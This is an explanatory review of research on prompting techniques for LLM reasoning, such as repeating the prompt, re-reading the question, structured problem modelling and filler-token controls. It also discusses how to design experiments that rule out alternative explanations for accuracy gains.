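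*Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tests a prompt that gives the question twice, with "Read the question again:" between the two copies, and then asks the model to think step by step. On GSM8K, this raised ChatGPT's score from 78.8 to 80.6 percent and Llama 2 70B's from 49.7 to 56.7 percent, but Llama 2 13B gained only 0.4 points. Scores peaked at two or three readings and then fell, which the researchers attribute partly to models starting to repeat the question themselves.

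That models process text in one direction may not explain the whole gain. When Xu and colleagues repeated the question without the phrase "Read the question again", ChatGPT scored 79.4 percent, and its gain was only a third as large as with the phrase. Yet both versions let the model use the first copy in the same way. The two scores differ by about 16 questions, though, so the difference could be chance.

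*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) reports a broader test, in which seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, were sent the whole prompt twice. When the models were asked not to reason, repetition did significantly better in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none. When they were asked to reason step by step, it did better in 5 of 28, worse in 1 and about the same in 22. At the paper's threshold of p < 0.1, about three of those 28 comparisons would be significant by chance alone.

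A plausible reason for the difference, given by Leviathan and colleagues, is that models often begin their reasoning by repeating parts of the prompt. The restated conditions then come after the question, so a second copy of the prompt adds little. Their multiple-choice results also fit this explanation. Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question, because with a single copy the model processes the options without the question as context.

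Models do not always comply when asked not to reason. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to give only the final answer and show no working under any circumstances, but the models still wrote more than 16 tokens a third of the time. Some of the 70 comparisons "without reasoning" may therefore include reasoning, which would probably make the benefit of repetition look smaller than it is for immediate answers. Ariel and colleagues also note that three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models, so the 28 comparisons with reasoning are more relevant to those models.

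Repetition may still help small models that reason. In tests by Widjaja and colleagues, a second copy of the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on GSM8K from 84.2 to 87.3 percent. The model almost certainly wrote out its working, since a related model ten times its size could do less than 42 percent of the calculations without it. But its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 62.5 to 60.3 percent. On GSM8K, a full copy worked better than adding either a summary or only the 15 percent of tokens that a small predictor scored as least predictable, both of which gave 85.5 percent.

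Repeating only the question seems less useful. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, gave five models each question once, three times or five times and found no significant difference on three reading-comprehension datasets. They also put the question both before and after the passage, so that the model could process the passage with the question in mind, but it did no better than when the question came only at the end. This result counts against the proposed explanation, at least for short factual questions. The study used only 500 questions from each dataset and could have missed a small gain.

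More copying by the model itself is not necessarily a good sign. Xu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's solutions repeated more of the question's wording after re-reading, which they interpreted as greater focus on the question. But *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) reports that on *GSM-Infinite*, with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 copied more of the prompt in its wrong answers than in its right ones, even among problems that needed the same number of steps. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning to discourage copying. Long prompts full of irrelevant text are a special case, though, and restating a three-sentence problem is much less likely to do harm.

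*Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) argues that models need training on repeated input to make full use of it. The paper is about labelling the words in a text, and nobody has shown that such training reduces misreadings of word problems.

### Writing a model of the problem first

Kumar and Rana (2025), in *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, propose a more structured form of restatement for planning tasks. They first prompt the language model to list the relevant objects or people, the properties that can change, the possible actions with their requirements and effects, and the constraints. This prompt ends with "Do not propose a solution yet." They then prompt the model for a step-by-step plan that uses only this description.

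For a medication schedule, the description might include the patient, the time of the last dose and a minimum of six hours between doses. A reader can check for the six-hour rule before reading the plan. This is an advantage over an ordinary chain of thought, where nothing shows that a condition was dropped.

The evidence that the method reduces errors is weak. Kumar and Rana themselves rated the answers to examples they had selected from tasks such as scheduling and route planning. They rated constraint violations "low" and unstated assumptions "rare" for their method, compared with "medium" and "frequent" for an ordinary chain of thought. They do not give the number of examples or violations, or say that the raters did not know which method had produced each answer. They also rated the clarity of the structure, on which a method that requires a structured list would almost certainly score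 well. They say in the abstract that ablation studies confirmed the importance of separating the two stages, but they report none in the results section.

The method is also risky when the first stage drops a condition, because the model is then instructed to use only the description and so to ignore that condition. Cao and colleagues found no benefit from a separate formulation stage when the solver could not see the original story. Keeping the original problem available and telling the model to check the plan against it would reduce this risk.

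### Ruling out other causes of a gain

A language model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so a longer prompt gives it more computation before it answers, even if the added text means nothing. Researchers can compare restating a problem with adding filler of similar length to test whether the restatement does more than add computation.

Leviathan and colleagues added full stops as filler, which brought no improvement. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that filler also failed to improve the results of two earlier models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, on common mathematics and question-answering tests.

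Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that this has changed for some models. Greenblatt asked for immediate answers to 907 fairly easy competition problems and to sets of generated arithmetic expressions. Each prompt gave the problem once, several times, or once followed by a count from 1 up to a number such as 100 or 300. Some of the results follow, in percent correct.

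| Model | Problems | Once | Repeated | With counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | competition | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | arithmetic | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | arithmetic | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | arithmetic | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |

Repeating the problem helped Claude Opus 4.5 hardly more than adding counting as filler. Without the counting control, one might have concluded that a second reading improved the model's understanding. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gained only from repetition, so the content of the added text mattered for them. But the arithmetic problems were bare expressions with no story to misread, so repetition can improve calculation too. A prompt that helps more than filler therefore hasn't necessarily improved reading.

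A new prompt also gives the model another chance to answer. On a set of logic questions about what is in front of or behind what, *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the same answer to an identical prompt 93.7 percent of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B only 64.8 percent. If a researcher collects 100 wrong answers and rerunning the same prompt would correct 30 of them, a new prompt that corrects 40 adds only about 10 corrections. As in Williamson and colleagues' rewording test, trying the new prompt only on questions the model got wrong also misses any correct answers that the new prompt would make wrong.

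A prompt can turn many correct answers into wrong ones. Zhang and Zhang tested a prompt that asks for very short notes instead of full working. On 120 questions, it corrected 20 of Phi's wrong answers and made 5 correct ones wrong. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it corrected only 5 and made 37 wrong. Another prompt corrected 10 of Qwen's answers and made 10 others wrong, so Qwen's score stayed at 88 out of 120.

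The table lists the main alternative explanations and the studies that tested them.

| Alternative explanation | Control | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| More text to process | Filler of similar length | Leviathan and colleagues; Greenblatt |
| Any request for care helps | A general request to pay attention | Yoshida and colleagues |
| More written reasoning | Immediate answers, or replies of equal length | Greenblatt |
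| Another attempt | The same number of samples for both prompts | Xu and colleagues; Zhong and colleagues; Yoshida and colleagues |
| Fewer unfinished replies | A count of replies that reach the token limit | Zhang and Zhang |

Zhong and colleagues tested whether another attempt explained the gain by taking the most common answer from ten samples. With this voting, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 86.4 percent using an ordinary chain of thought and 88.6 percent using DUP. Xu and colleagues found a smaller but significant difference, 85.8 percent without re-reading and 86.9 percent with it. Extra samples therefore don't explain all of either gain. But voting over ten ordinary solutions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 7.5 points, more than twice as much as DUP did with single answers.

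None of these studies combines a filler control with a count of misreadings. A good experiment would give the model every problem four times: with the ordinary prompt, with the same prompt again, with filler, and with a restatement of equal length. People who did not know which prompt produced each solution would then label the errors.

An even more precise test would restate only one condition. In the egg problem, one reminder could repeat that the friend has at least 200 eggs, and another of the same length could repeat that one egg is left over. If only the first reminder changed the answer from 157 to 313, extra text and general encouragement could not explain the correction. Li, Krishnan and Padman made a similar comparison between stating an implied constraint and adding a neutral sentence.

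### Choosing a method

The fix that needs the least computation is editing the problem itself, which requires no extra call to the model. A person who controls the wording can delete irrelevant facts and state any condition that the text only implies. Paired tests show that both irrelevant facts and implied conditions affect accuracy.

Repeating the prompt is a reasonable first choice when its wording can't be changed and the model answers without reasoning. Repetition doubles the input, but it did not lengthen the replies in Leviathan and colleagues' tests. A reasoning model will probably benefit little, and the second copy becomes expensive when the prompt is very long.

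A short checklist is easy to add and has the best-controlled evidence for reducing dropped and invented conditions, though the gains for two of the three models were under one point. Checking the final answer against the problem will catch a violated limit, such as the minimum of 200 eggs, but not an omission, such as the 18 new plants in the gardening problem. The model therefore also has to check that it has used each relevant quantity.

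To catch a misread question, the model can restate what the problem asks for and check whether its last calculation gives that quantity. This would catch an answer that gives a time instead of a distance. A version of DUP that puts all three stages in one prompt did about as well as the full version, so a separate call for each stage is probably unnecessary.

Misread relations are harder to prevent, because a model can copy "30 more than" correctly and still calculate as if it said "30". Substituting the answer back into the original statement can help. If the problem says there are 30 more gold coins than silver, an answer of 30 gold and 80 silver fails this check. But the model may misread the sentence again while checking. Voting over several samples helps only if the model usually reads the sentence correctly. If it doesn't, a different model or a person has to do the check. Rebuilding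 the problem from the solution, as in RCoT, takes several more model calls.

Training makes sense mainly for people who develop a model or use it on a large scale. Cao and colleagues improved scores on both stories and original problems by training on a mixture of the two, but they used 100,000 examples. Users should test any method on their own model and problems, and count the correct answers it makes wrong as well as the wrong answers it corrects.
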